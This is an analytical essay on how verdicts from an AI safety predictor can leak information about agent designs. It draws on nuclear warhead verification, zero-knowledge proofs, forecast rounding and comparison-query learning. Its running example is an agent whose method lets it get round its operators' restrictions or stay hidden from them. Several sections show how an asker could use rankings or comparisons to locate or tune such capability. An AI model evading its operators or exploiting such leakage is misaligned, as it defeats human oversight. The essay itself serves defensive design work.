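The closest working precedent is the inspection of objects that a country presents as nuclear warheads for dismantlement. That country, the host, wants to reveal nothing about how they are made. Past treaties mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, covered only deployed long-range weapons. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that hosts are careful because facts such as a weapon's explosive yield relative to its mass could help another country develop a better one sooner.

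The traditional solution is an information barrier. An instrument takes detailed radiation measurements of the object, a sealed system analyses them, and the inspector sees only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

The analysis can take two forms. In an attribute check, the instrument tests for a few unclassified properties that the parties have agreed on. A joint project of Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which ran from 1996 to 2002, confirmed only that plutonium was present, that its mass met a minimum, and that its isotope mix was within limits. In a template check, the instrument compares the object's full radiation fingerprint with that of a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine.

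In the 2012 conference paper *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston favour templates over fixed attributes for deep cuts in arsenals because attributes are easier to fake. Once the parties have set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which deceptions will pass. A published harm threshold has the same weakness, since a developer can adjust a design until it scores just under the limit.

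Both kinds of check require the host and the inspector to trust the box. The host needs to know that the box won't pass secrets to the inspector, and the inspector needs to know that the green light comes from a real measurement. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser report that the host usually supplies the equipment, which reassures the host but makes it extremely difficult for the inspector to rule out hidden switches.

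If the inspector supplies it instead, even a single pass/fail light can betray the host. Philippe, Barak and Glaser point out that a dishonest device could produce a planned sequence of passes and fails that answers some other question, unknown to the host. Their remedy is a barrier that the parties use once:

1. The inspector supplies the device, and the host takes custody of it.
2. The host measures the objects in front of the inspector and commits to the results without yet releasing them.
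3. The host keeps the device and tests it in any way, including taking it apart.
4. Once satisfied that the device is honest, the host releases the results.

Checking a modern chip for hidden functions is close to impossible, because its millions of components are smaller than X-ray imaging can resolve. Kowitt and colleagues therefore built a barrier with no digital electronics in the measurement path. It has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, and the raw detector signal reaches only 15 of them. The rest handle timing signals and counts, and a row of lights displays the total. In tests at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, it distinguished highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine warhead part, from depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. The barrier's components are easy to inspect, but somebody could substitute a doctored one in the factory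 or in transit. Kowitt and colleagues leave a procedure for ruling that out to future work.

### The zero-knowledge protocol

Cryptographers had meanwhile found a way, called a zero-knowledge proof, to convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The 2012 paper illustrates it with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, picks a large random number for each pair, and puts that many marbles in both of its buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles, which makes him fairly sure that the tenth pair is equal too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If the totals match, so do the bags, and Bob still doesn't know how many marbles were in them.

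*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a test in which a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and makes a shadow image on an array of detectors, with fewer counts behind dense parts. The host sets up the test so that nobody ever sees this image, because it would reveal the warhead's design.

1. The parties agree on a reference warhead, perhaps one that the inspector picks from a deployed missile, and on a total count for every detector, called N_max.
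2. In private, the host loads each detector with the negative of the reference image. If N_max is 1,000 and the reference lets 300 counts through at some spot, the host preloads 700 there. Where the reference lets 650 through, the preload is 350.
3. The host brings out a preloaded array for each object. The inspector decides at random which array goes with which object, including the reference.
4. The beam runs, and the new counts add to the preloaded ones. Both sides monitor the strength of the beam.
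5. The inspector reads the detectors. Behind a genuine item every one shows 1,000, apart from random noise. If a fake lets 400 counts through where the reference lets 300, that detector shows 1,100.

The noise carries no information either. The preload and beam counts are independent and follow Poisson distributions, so their total does too, with mean and variance N_max whatever the split between them. An inspector who knew only N_max could therefore have generated the same numbers without the measurement.

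The random assignment in step 3 guards against a host who submits a fake warhead with a preload made to match it. With one fake and one reference, there is a 50% chance that both get their own preloads. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Larger batches need fewer rounds to reach the same confidence. If the host hides one fake among 25 items tested alongside the reference, Philippe, Barak and Glaser calculate a 96% chance that a single round exposes it.

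Some of the team later tried the method on real objects. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes as the "warhead" and hid it under an aluminium hood. They placed seven bubble detectors behind it. These are glass tubes of gel full of tiny superheated droplets. When a fast neutron interacts with a droplet, the droplet becomes a visible bubble that stays in place. The detectors need no electronics, and bubbles from successive exposures add up, which makes preloading possible.

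Each exposure to 14-MeV neutrons lasted about four minutes, with a target of about 120 bubbles per detector. The team ran every case ten times and added the counts, which gave an N_max of 1,191. The table gives the probability that a genuine item's count would differ from N_max by at least as much as the tested item's did.

| Tested item | Probability if it were genuine |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 47% |
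| Left and right swapped | Under 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| One steel cube added | Under 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in 10 quadrillion |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3% |

The identical item produced only noise, as the theory predicts. A treaty that rejected items only below 1% would have passed the last fake. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small. They used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so the experiment supports the principle more than the instrument. Princeton University (2016) listed open questions, including how to confirm the reference warhead, how to make inspectors trust the preloads, and whether anyone can safely point a neutron beam at a real warhead.

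### Where the protocol can leak

A panel of weapons-laboratory researchers reviewed the 2014 protocol in a tabletop exercise. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) liked the inspector's last-minute choice but concluded that the analogy with cryptography "breaks down quickly". They mainly objected that the protocol shows only that objects are identical. Without a reference object that the inspector independently trusts, they could all be empty containers.

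They also found that secrecy depends on the test going well, because any mismatch leaves part of the preload visible. If the beam never came on, the detectors would show the complete negative of the warhead.

Small errors also leak information, but slowly. Suppose a slight misalignment adds 1% to one detector's count in every test. With an N_max of 1,200, that is 12 extra bubbles, well within the random noise of about 35. Over 100 tests the extra bubbles add up to 1,200, while the noise in the total grows only to about 350, so an inspector who kept the records would see the edge of a component. One remedy the panel suggests is to pool all the detectors and count them without regard to position.

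Marleau later developed a method that needs no preload. Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* describes a rotating mask that projects one object's image and the other's negative onto a single detector. If the objects are identical, the images cancel out and the count rate stays constant, so the inspector can run the measurement in person. The method worked on identical plutonium dioxide hemispheres, although a slight misalignment could still reveal outlines. It also requires an agreed reference warhead.

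Another approach only limits what inspectors can learn. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, the host places a filter of undisclosed composition in the beam with the object. Inspectors can at most work out the combined mass and isotopes of the two, which gives an upper bound for the warhead. The host can make that bound too high to be useful by using a thicker filter.

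### What carries over to a predictor

In the warhead protocols, the parties agree before the inspection starts on N_max, the statistical test and how big a difference counts as significant. For a predictor, the harm, the time limit and the threshold likewise need to be fixed before anyone submits a design. Otherwise the asker can shift the question towards capability, for instance by replacing "will this agent take a forbidden action?" with "could this agent stay hidden from its operators for a month?"

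Limiting the output also applies here, as does the warning about planned sequences of passes and fails. A one-bit reply limits how much information it reveals, but it doesn't guarantee that the bit answers the stated question. An auditor would need to check that "unsafe" doesn't actually mean "works".

A predictor can partly copy the warhead test's approach of not storing the secret. After a successful warhead test, the detectors contain nothing that needs hiding. A predictor could likewise discard the design and its intermediate estimates after each verdict, which suits the Scientist AI because it is memoryless. But the predictor presumably has to assess what the agent can do to judge whether it is dangerous, so the sensitive information exists while the predictor is working. This makes it similar to an information barrier, with the same problem of who supplies the box.

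Inspectors can take a warhead off a missile to use as a reference, but nobody has a certified safe superintelligent agent to compare a new design with. Comparing one untested AI design with another would not show whether either is safe.

Inspectors can also check their result by exposing the detectors again to confirm that they work, and Marleau and colleagues suggest letting the inspector bring an object that should fail the test. An asker could similarly submit old designs whose behaviour is on record, but this wouldn't test the predictor on the worrying designs, which nobody has built. To check a "safe" verdict on one of those, the asker would have to build the agent.

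The parties to a warhead test can also make the chance of a wrong result as small as they like by repeating the test with fresh random choices. But the Scientist AI returns the same probability each time it is asked the same question, so asking again won't correct a mistaken verdict.

### What zero knowledge leaves in view

Philippe, Barak and Glaser call a proof perfectly zero-knowledge if any two objects that have the claimed property produce observations with the same probability distribution. For a predictor, this condition means that the verdict on equally safe designs doesn't depend on whether the method works, which limits leakage.

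Meeting that condition doesn't eliminate leakage, because a zero-knowledge proof guarantees only that the verifier can do nothing he couldn't have done by believing the claim. Believing that an object matches the reference warhead doesn't help an inspector build one, but believing that a network agent would get round its operators' restrictions raises an engineer's confidence that the agent's method works from 20% to 64%. A perfect zero-knowledge version of that verdict would still leak 0.21 bits. Better cryptography can't remove this leak, because all of it comes from the truth of the statement. The designer can only choose a statement whose truth is less informative, such as "the predictor could not establish that this design is safe", and accept that the asker also learns less about safety.

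The 2014 protocol also protects the host only when the host is honest and the item is genuine. A failed inspection leaves a residual image, which helps to deter cheating, and an honest host expects failures to be rare. A predictor's equivalent of a failed inspection is an "unsafe" verdict, which may be common and is usually more revealing than "safe" to anyone wondering whether a method works. An information barrier is a better model for a predictor because its red light reveals no more detail than its green one. However, whoever runs the predictor could in principle read everything the verdict leaves out.

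## Giving risk categories and rounded probabilities

An asker who gets the verdict "unsafe" will usually want to know how unsafe, and the obvious way to answer is with a probability. But "70%" can reveal far more than "unsafe" about whether a method works, even though it commits the predictor to less. Rounding the probability or replacing it with a risk category sometimes prevents this and sometimes makes no difference.

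### How an honest probability gives the method away

In the network example, the untried method has a 20% chance of working, and the agent is unsafe with probability 0.7 if it works and 0.1 if it fails. The always-right verdict came from a predictor that knew whether each agent was safe. A second predictor can tell from the design whether the method works, but it can't be sure whether the agent will get round its operators' restrictions, because that depends on things it can't foresee, such as who will be on duty when something goes wrong. It therefore gives a 70% probability that the agent is unsafe for every design that works and 10% for every design that fails.

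The predictor is perfectly calibrated, since seven in ten of the designs rated 70% turn out unsafe, as does one in ten of those rated 10%. Yet anyone who sees "70%" can be certain that the method works, and anyone who sees "10%" can be certain that it fails. The rating leaks 0.72 bits, which is all the information there is about the protected fact, compared with 0.21 bits for the always-right verdict.

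The probability is also a worse guide to safety than the verdict. For a calibrated forecast, the information about its own event is the starting uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that remains:

I(S; A) = h(average forecast) − average of h(forecast)

Here h(p) is the Shannon entropy of an event with probability p. The formula holds because the forecast is calibrated, so the chance of harm given the forecast equals the forecast, and the asker's remaining uncertainty is h(forecast). The average forecast is 22%, and h(22%) is 0.76 bits. The average of h(70%) and h(10%), weighted 20% and 80%, is 0.55 bits. The forecast therefore gives 0.21 bits about safety, compared with 0.76 for the verdict.

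This predictor therefore reveals more than three times as much about the method as about safety. The upper bound that normally prevents this applies only if equally safe designs get each answer at the same rate, whether or not they work. That condition never holds here, because the answer depends directly on the method. Calibration restricts how the numbers relate to harm, but not what else they reveal.

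A less certain predictor has the same problem to a lesser degree. If it thinks the method has probability p of working, its forecast of harm is 0.7 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p), and an asker who knows the 0.7 and the 0.1 can solve for p:

p = (forecast − 0.1) / 0.6

If the predictor would forecast 70% when certain that the method works and 10% when certain that it doesn't, then a forecast of 64% means that the predictor is 90% sure the method works, and 40% means that it is 50% sure. An asker who doesn't know the 70% and 10% figures could estimate them by submitting designs whose methods have a known record. The better calibrated the predictor, the better this works.

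### Two repairs and what they cost

One fix is to give a range wide enough to include the probabilities for both designs that work and designs that fail. If the predictor answers "between 5% and 75%" for every design of this type, the answer is true and doesn't reveal which designs work.

Bengio and colleagues define a format that can do this, called a confidence classifier. It answers True for probabilities near 1, False for probabilities near 0, and Unknown for everything in between. With cut-offs at 5% and 95%, both 70% and 10% come out as Unknown. The result depends heavily on the cut-offs, though. If False covers everything up to 15%, designs that fail get False and designs that work get Unknown, so the answers again reveal which designs work.

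The other fix is to forecast using only what the asker already knows. The asker gives the method a 20% chance of working, so the forecast is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 22%, whether or not the method works. This forecast is also calibrated, since 22 in every 100 such designs are unsafe, and it reveals nothing because the asker could have calculated it alone.

The table compares these answers with the exact probability and with three equal bands (under 33%, 33% to 67%, over 67%). The error in the last column is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. For each band, the forecast is its midpoint.

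| Format | What the asker sees | Bits about the method | Bits about safety | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 70% or 10% | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.114 |
| Three equal bands | High or low | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.121 |
| One wide band | 5% to 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.204 |
| Forecast from the asker's knowledge | 22% | 0 | 0 | 0.172 |

The three equal bands are the worst choice because they lose some accuracy and still leak as much as the exact number, since 70% and 10% fall in different bands. Coarsening an answer protects a secret only if it merges answers whose difference would reveal the secret.

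Both repairs remove everything the answer conveyed about safety. No format could do better in this example, because the forecast varies only with the method, so hiding the method also hides the differences in risk. Suppose a company builds every design whose stated risk is under 30%. With exact probabilities, it would build 80 of every 100 designs, and 8 of those would be unsafe. If every design gets 22%, it would build all 100, and 22 would be unsafe, including 14 that the predictor had rated at 70%. With the wide band, a careful company would build nothing and lose 78 safe designs. The wide band is probably the better repair when the harm is serious, since it at least shows that the predictor hasn't cleared the design.

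The repairs lose less safety information when the predictor also knows something about safety that is unrelated to the method. Suppose a quarter of designs have an unprotected network connection through which outsiders could hijack the agent, and the flaw is equally common in designs that work and designs that fail. With the flaw, the risk is 95% if the method works and 80% if it fails. Without it, the risk is 70% or 10%, as before. Two bands that meet at 75% separate the flawed designs from the rest, giving 0.22 bits about safety and none about the method. This works only because the boundary falls between the two groups, so a designer has to know roughly where the forecasts lie before choosing the bands.

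The predictor must know what the asker knows to give a forecast from the asker's knowledge. If the asker actually gives the method a 5% chance of working, their own calculation would give a 13% risk of harm, so an answer of 22% would reveal that someone better informed puts the method's chance at 20%. A forecast based on public knowledge leaks information only to people who haven't already absorbed that knowledge.

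The 22% would also need an accurate label, such as "the probability for someone who knows only what you have submitted." Presenting it as the predictor's own estimate would be false, because that estimate is 70% or 10%. Bengio and colleagues already distinguish the number the predictor computes from the number the surrounding software releases, and the two may differ.

### How much fits in a number

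As with the yes/no verdict, a format with N possible replies can leak at most log₂ N bits on average.

| Format | Possible replies | Most it can leak on average |
|---|---|---|
| Five risk bands | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Whole percentages, 0% to 100% | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Percentages to two decimals, such as 13.70% | 10,001 | 13.3 bits |

Identifying one part among a dozen takes about 3.6 bits. An answer chosen from five risk bands can't do that reliably, but a whole-number percentage could. In the 2026 Scientist AI design, the released answer is either "no prediction" or a multiple of 1/2^B strictly between 0 and 1, where B is a number of binary digits. That makes exactly 2^B possible replies, so one answer can carry at most B bits, and the choice of B controls both leakage and precision.

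Real answers usually leak much less than the limit. In the network example, only two percentages occur, and they leak 0.72 bits. The limit is most useful when the designer can't estimate how the answers relate to the protected fact, because it holds whatever that relationship is.

The later digits of a precise probability can help an asker find a hidden cause that two risks share. Suppose an asker submits two agents from unrelated projects, one that runs a computer network and one that schedules trains, and the predictor gives both a 31.7% risk. Unrelated risks would rarely agree to a tenth of a percentage point, so the match suggests a common cause, such as a planning component that both agents contain. If the predictor thinks there is a 31.7% chance that this component is capable enough to get round human operators, and every other risk is negligible, every agent that contains it will get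 31.7%. The asker then knows which part to study, which is more than knowing that one design works.

Suppose the asker is initially 5% sure that the two agents share a main source of risk, and unrelated forecasts are spread evenly over about 1,000 values. If the two agents' forecasts match, the odds rise by a factor of about 1,000, and the asker becomes 98% sure. If the predictor sorted its answers into ten equal bands, a match would raise the odds by a factor of only about 10, and the asker would become 34% sure.

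This kind of link is harder to see in people's forecasts because people like round numbers. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) found that, in a large set of predictions about world politics, 49% were multiples of ten percentage points and another 25% were other multiples of five. Two people who both answer 70% may simply have rounded. A predictor doesn't favor round numbers unless its designers build that in.

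### What rounding costs in accuracy

Friedman and his co-authors studied whether precise probabilities contain information or just false confidence. US intelligence guidelines ask analysts to describe probabilities with phrases such as "likely", which divide the scale into seven ranges. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests.

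The researchers measured the squared error of the forecasts, rounded each one to the midpoint of its range, and measured the error again. The table shows the average increase in error. The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year.

| Ranges | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
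| 7, equal | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| 7, as in the 2015 intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |

Rounding reduces the accuracy of good forecasters most. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004. With two ranges, that forecast becomes 25% and the error becomes 0.0625, about 156 times as large. Ratios like this raise the superforecasters' average increase in error well above the median, which is 142% for two ranges and 10% for seven equal ones. A trustworthy predictor would presumably resemble the superforecasters more than the untrained volunteers, so a coarse format would waste much of its skill.

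With seven equal ranges, the superforecasters' error rose by an average of 86% for forecasts in the lowest range (up to 14%), but by less than 2% for forecasts near 50%. This matters for safety verdicts because, for a serious harm, the question is often whether the risk is 1% or 5%, and hardly ever whether it is 45% or 55%. This difference in error probably also explains why the official guidelines, which use narrower ranges at both ends of the scale, did better on average than seven equal ranges.

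These figures may not fully apply to a predictor. The average forecast came eleven weeks before its question closed, whereas a safety verdict may concern years. The researchers also did the rounding themselves, so the study doesn't show how readers would have interpreted the words. Friedman and colleagues recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He thought this meant that the odds were favourable. A risk category therefore needs a published numerical range, or two readers may draw opposite conclusions from it.

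Rounding the odds instead of the probability is one way to keep useful precision. Rounding odds to the nearest power of two turns 1% into about 0.8% and 5% into about 6%, so the two remain distinct. Rounding the probability to the nearest ten percentage points turns 1% into 0%, which is dangerously misleading when the outcome is a catastrophe.

A designer can also test how precise a predictor's probabilities really are. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a forum post, describes a procedure that rounds or slightly disturbs past forecasts with known outcomes and scores them again. It increases the disturbance until the score becomes significantly worse, and that point marks the forecaster's true precision. Further digits add no measurable information about harm but could still serve as a fingerprint, so the predictor might as well drop them.

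Rounding has a longer history as a defence in machine-learning security, with discouraging results. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model's confidence scores, the probabilities it assigns to each possible name. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.1 defeated the attack. Later attacks did not need the scores. Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) that an attacker who sees only the model's top answer can often tell whether a particular record was in its training data. The attacker measures how much the input must be altered before the answer changes. Such attacks need many queries, and an asker who can repeat a question with small changes could undo a predictor's rounding in much the same way.

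### Choosing where to cut

Suppose the predictor sorts 100 designs, 20 of which work, into the four ranges from the earlier threshold example. The estimates fall as follows. The last column assumes that the predictor is calibrated.

| Estimated probability of harm | Working designs | Failing designs | Belief that the method works | Share that turn out unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 1 | 40 | 2% | 0.5% |
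| 1% to 10% | 3 | 24 | 11% | 5% |
| 10% to 50% | 6 | 12 | 33% | 25% |
| Over 50% | 10 | 4 | 71% | 75% |

Merging ranges lowers the leakage, but it also lowers what the asker learns about safety.

| Categories | Bits about the method | Bits about safety |
|---|---|---|
| All four ranges | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Under 1%, 1% to 50%, over 50% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Two, divided at 10% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Two, divided at 50% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
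| Two, divided at 1% | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Going from four categories to two reduces leakage less than one might hope, and where the cut falls matters almost as much as the number of categories. Dividing at 50% is the most efficient of these options. It gives as much information about safety as dividing at 10% and leaks a little less. However, a single reply of "over 50%" still raises the asker's belief to 71%.

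In the three-category version, the middle category contains 9 working designs and 36 failing ones. This is the same 20 to 80 split as the whole set, so an asker who gets "medium" learns nothing about the method, and all of the leakage comes from "low" and "high". A designer who can move the boundaries can look for this kind of balance, but it holds only for the assumed numbers and would shift for an asker with different side knowledge.

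### Combining likelihood and severity

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that combines ratings of how often something happens and how bad it would be into one priority level. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

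Risk categories can rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. For example, a matrix might count a probability as high if it is at least 50%, and a loss as major if it is at least $10 million. It gives "high" priority if both hold, "medium" if one does and "low" if neither does. A 49% chance of losing $9.9 million rates "low", though the expected loss is almost $4.9 million. A 1% chance of losing $10 million rates "medium", though the expected loss is only $100,000.

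The failure is worst when frequent harms are mild and rare ones are severe. Cox showed that a risk matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The risks of AI agents probably fit this pattern, since nuisances like a wrong order are common and an escape from human control would be rare. He also noted that different users can give the same risk opposite ratings, because rating severity takes judgement when the consequences are uncertain.

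A risk matrix hides capability better than separate ratings of likelihood and severity. The harm an agent could do closely tracks its capabilities, so a severity rating of "catastrophic" would reveal a lot about them. A combined rating of "medium" could describe either a weak, clumsy agent or a powerful, well-controlled one. That ambiguity also makes the combined rating a poor basis for a decision. If the only aim is to hide severity, a single probability for one precisely defined harm avoids the matrix's misranking, and the asker doesn't have to guess what the levels mean.

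### Margins at the edges of a band

A predictor can report the wrong risk band because its estimate only approximates the ideal probability, the one perfect reasoning would reach from the same data and starting assumptions. If the estimate is 19% and the ideal probability is 21%, "below 20%" is wrong.

Bengio and colleagues deal with this by adding a margin. Let δ be a limit on the predictor's error that holds with high probability. If the estimate lies between l + δ and h − δ, the ideal number lies between l and h with the same high probability. For example, if the bands meet at 5%, 20% and 50% and the error is at most 3 points, an estimate of 13.7% justifies "between 5% and 20%" because it lies between 8% and 17%. An estimate of 18% doesn't justify any band. Every band must also be wider than 2δ, so narrow bands at the low end of the scale, where precision is most valuable, need a very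 accurate predictor.

The predictor should return the lowest upper limit that exceeds its estimate by more than the margin, so 13.7% gets "below 20%", 18% gets "below 50%", and anything from 47% up gets no limit. Every estimate then has a justified answer, and there are still only four replies. A separate "borderline" reply for estimates like 18% would be worse, because it would tell the asker that the estimate lies between 17% and 23%, which is narrower than either neighbouring band.

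The guarantee depends on training bringing the predictor close to the ideal number on the sort of questions it will face, and Bengio and colleagues accept that some rare questions may still get overconfident answers. Questions about agents unlike any that exist seem likely to be among them. The ideal number itself can also be wrong about the world if there is too little data.

Besides preserving secrecy, a band can stay correct after people act on it. Bengio and colleagues point out that releasing a prediction can change the thing predicted, and they want the released number to still be the predictor's estimate after accounting for the effect of releasing it. If a manager reads "13.7%" and adds a spending check that cuts the risk to 9%, the number is out of date, but "between 5% and 20%" is still correct.

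### Categories in public use

AI companies already publish risk categories for their models, and most of these describe capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a High level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a Critical level for models that could open up unprecedented ones. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could help someone make novel chemical or biological weapons.

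A category defined by capability reveals that capability. If a company says that a model has reached its Critical level for cyberattacks, rivals learn that current techniques can produce such a model. Rounding can't hide this, because the category is itself the protected fact. In the network example, a category that meant "the method works" would leak all 0.72 bits. A category based on the harm that remains after safeguards would reveal less, since a powerful agent under tight control and a weak one under no control could share a level. Capability levels are still useful for models that already exist, because companies can use them to decide when to strengthen security and to warn defenders about what attackers may soon have. But they are a poor template for judging designs that nobody has built.

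The US government has tried to separate the measurement of a model's capabilities from the label the model receives. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA to develop a classified process for benchmarking what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies. Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using any of this as a compulsory licence.

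The Next Web reported that both the threshold and the benchmarks are classified. In August, the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and only participating companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the unknowns.

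An outsider who hears that a model is covered learns only that it exceeds some unknown level, and developers can't easily tune a model to score just below a threshold they haven't seen. The order also lets officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so trusted readers can get more detail than everyone else. But outsiders can't check whether the label is based on a sensible measure. If designations become known, an observer could also work out roughly where the threshold lies by comparing public test scores for models on each side of it.

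A statement can also reveal a capability without using any risk category. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, three US agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography currently in use. The agencies didn't name the affected systems, and they judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Attackers therefore don't know where to look, but they do know that AI can find such weaknesses, which may be enough to make them start looking. Defenders also don't know which systems are weak, so they have to speed up upgrades generally, as the agencies asked.

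## Giving comparative and conditional answers

A predictor can avoid stating a probability by comparing two designs ("A is riskier than B") or by attaching a condition ("safe if a person approves every change"). Both replies can still reveal capability detail, though they sound vaguer than a number. A few comparisons together can reveal a lot, and a condition can point to the part that makes an agent work.

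### What a ranking reveals

A comparison of two designs has two possible replies, so it leaks at most 1 bit. A ranking of ten designs by risk has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so it can leak up to 21.8 bits, compared with at most 10 bits for ten yes/no verdicts.

A ranking can also be informative when verdicts aren't. Suppose an engineer is designing an agent with three optional parts (a rehearsal step, a long memory and a web browser) and submits all eight combinations. If every combination is over the risk limit, she gets eight "unsafe" verdicts and learns nothing about the parts. But a ranking might list the four designs with the rehearsal step as the four riskiest. If the step had no effect on risk, this would happen at most one time in 70. If the step is the main source of risk, it will happen nearly every time. If she was 10% sure beforehand that the step was the main source, she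 should now be about 89% sure.

A ranking alone doesn't show how large the risks are, because "A is riskier than B" could mean 2% against 1% or 90% against 45%. But the asker can estimate a risk by including agents of known risk in the comparisons. Suppose they have 127 old agents whose records put their risks at 1/128, 2/128 and so on up to 127/128. Comparing a new design with the agent at 64/128 shows which half of the scale the design is in. The next comparison narrows this to a quarter, and after seven the asker knows the risk to within 1/128, or less than one percentage point.

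Nobody has 127 such agents, but an asker may not need them. Seven tosses of a fair coin have 128 equally likely outcomes, so anyone can write a statement about coin tosses whose probability is any multiple of 1/128. If the predictor will compare any two statements, the asker can use these statements as references in place of the agents. The format therefore has to restrict what askers can compare.

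Databases that reveal only the order of their entries have the same weakness. *A Survey on Property-Preserving Database Encryption Techniques in the Cloud* (2023) describes an attack on a staff database that encrypts salaries but preserves their order. The attacker adds an invented employee with a known salary, sorts the list, and sees whether the target earns more. *Rank-Based Inference over Web Databases* (2014) shows that a planned series of searches can reveal attributes that people have marked as private, because those people's positions in the results change from one search to the next.

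### Learning a hidden rule from comparisons

Comparisons can also reveal the rule that separates safe designs from unsafe ones. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner who wants to label a large pool of examples with as few questions as possible. For AI designs, the labels would be "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose that each design is a point on a plane, with memory size on one axis and how far ahead it plans on the other, and that an unknown straight line separates safe designs from unsafe ones. An asker who gets only yes/no verdicts may have to ask about essentially every point in the worst case. Kane and colleagues also let the learner ask which of two points is closer to the line.

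1. Pick 30 points at random and get a verdict on each.
2. Use comparisons to find the unsafe point closest to the line. Call it q.
3. Draw the tightest convex outline around the unsafe points, and find q's two neighbours on it, p and r.
4. Label every point in the wedge between the directions from q to p and from q to r as unsafe. Both p and r are at least as far from the line as q, so moving from q in either direction, or in any mixture of the two, never brings a point closer to the line.
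5. Do the same on the safe side, then start again with the points that still have no label.

Each round takes at most 60 questions and has at least an even chance of labelling half the remaining points. For a million designs, that comes to about 2,500 questions on average.

The result has conditions. The replies must be exact, and the rule must have the assumed shape. With three or more features, some sets of points need about as many questions as there are points. Kane and colleagues construct such sets by finding points that many candidate rules rank in the same order, which makes comparisons useless. Comparisons become efficient again under either of two conditions:

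- Each point has a short description. With descriptions of B bits and n points, the number of questions grows roughly as B × log n.
- No point is extremely close to the boundary. The number then grows roughly as d × log(ρ/γ) × log n, where d is the number of features, ρ is the largest distance of any point from the origin, and γ is the smallest distance of any point from the boundary.

A checklist of N yes/no features meets the first condition. It describes 2^N possible designs, and the learner can label them all with about N² questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. With verdicts alone, the number of questions would grow exponentially with N.

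*The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) overcomes the difficulty in three or more dimensions under weak assumptions about how the points are distributed. The boundary between safe and unsafe AI agents is probably not straight, so these numbers won't apply exactly. But a designer who treats a comparison as just another yes/no answer may badly underestimate how much a series of comparisons reveals.

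Some askers care more about finding the best design than about learning the rule. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) gives a method for finding the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped function by asking only which of two points is lower. Over a moderate range of accuracies, the method needs no more comparisons than the best methods need exact values, apart from logarithmic factors. Getting 100 times closer to the minimum takes about ten times as many comparisons. If a predictor will compare agents on how likely they are to break the network, an asker could use the replies to tune an agent for competence, since clumsy agents also break things.

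Random errors in the replies give only weak protection. If each reply is right more often than not and the errors are independent, the asker can repeat the question and take a majority vote. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) notes that the number of repeats grows with the inverse square of the advantage over guessing. Replies that are right 55% of the time need about 25 times as many repeats as replies that are right 75% of the time. Storing the random error for each question would defeat simple repetition, but the asker could still try small variations of the design. Limiting the number of questions gives more reliable protection.

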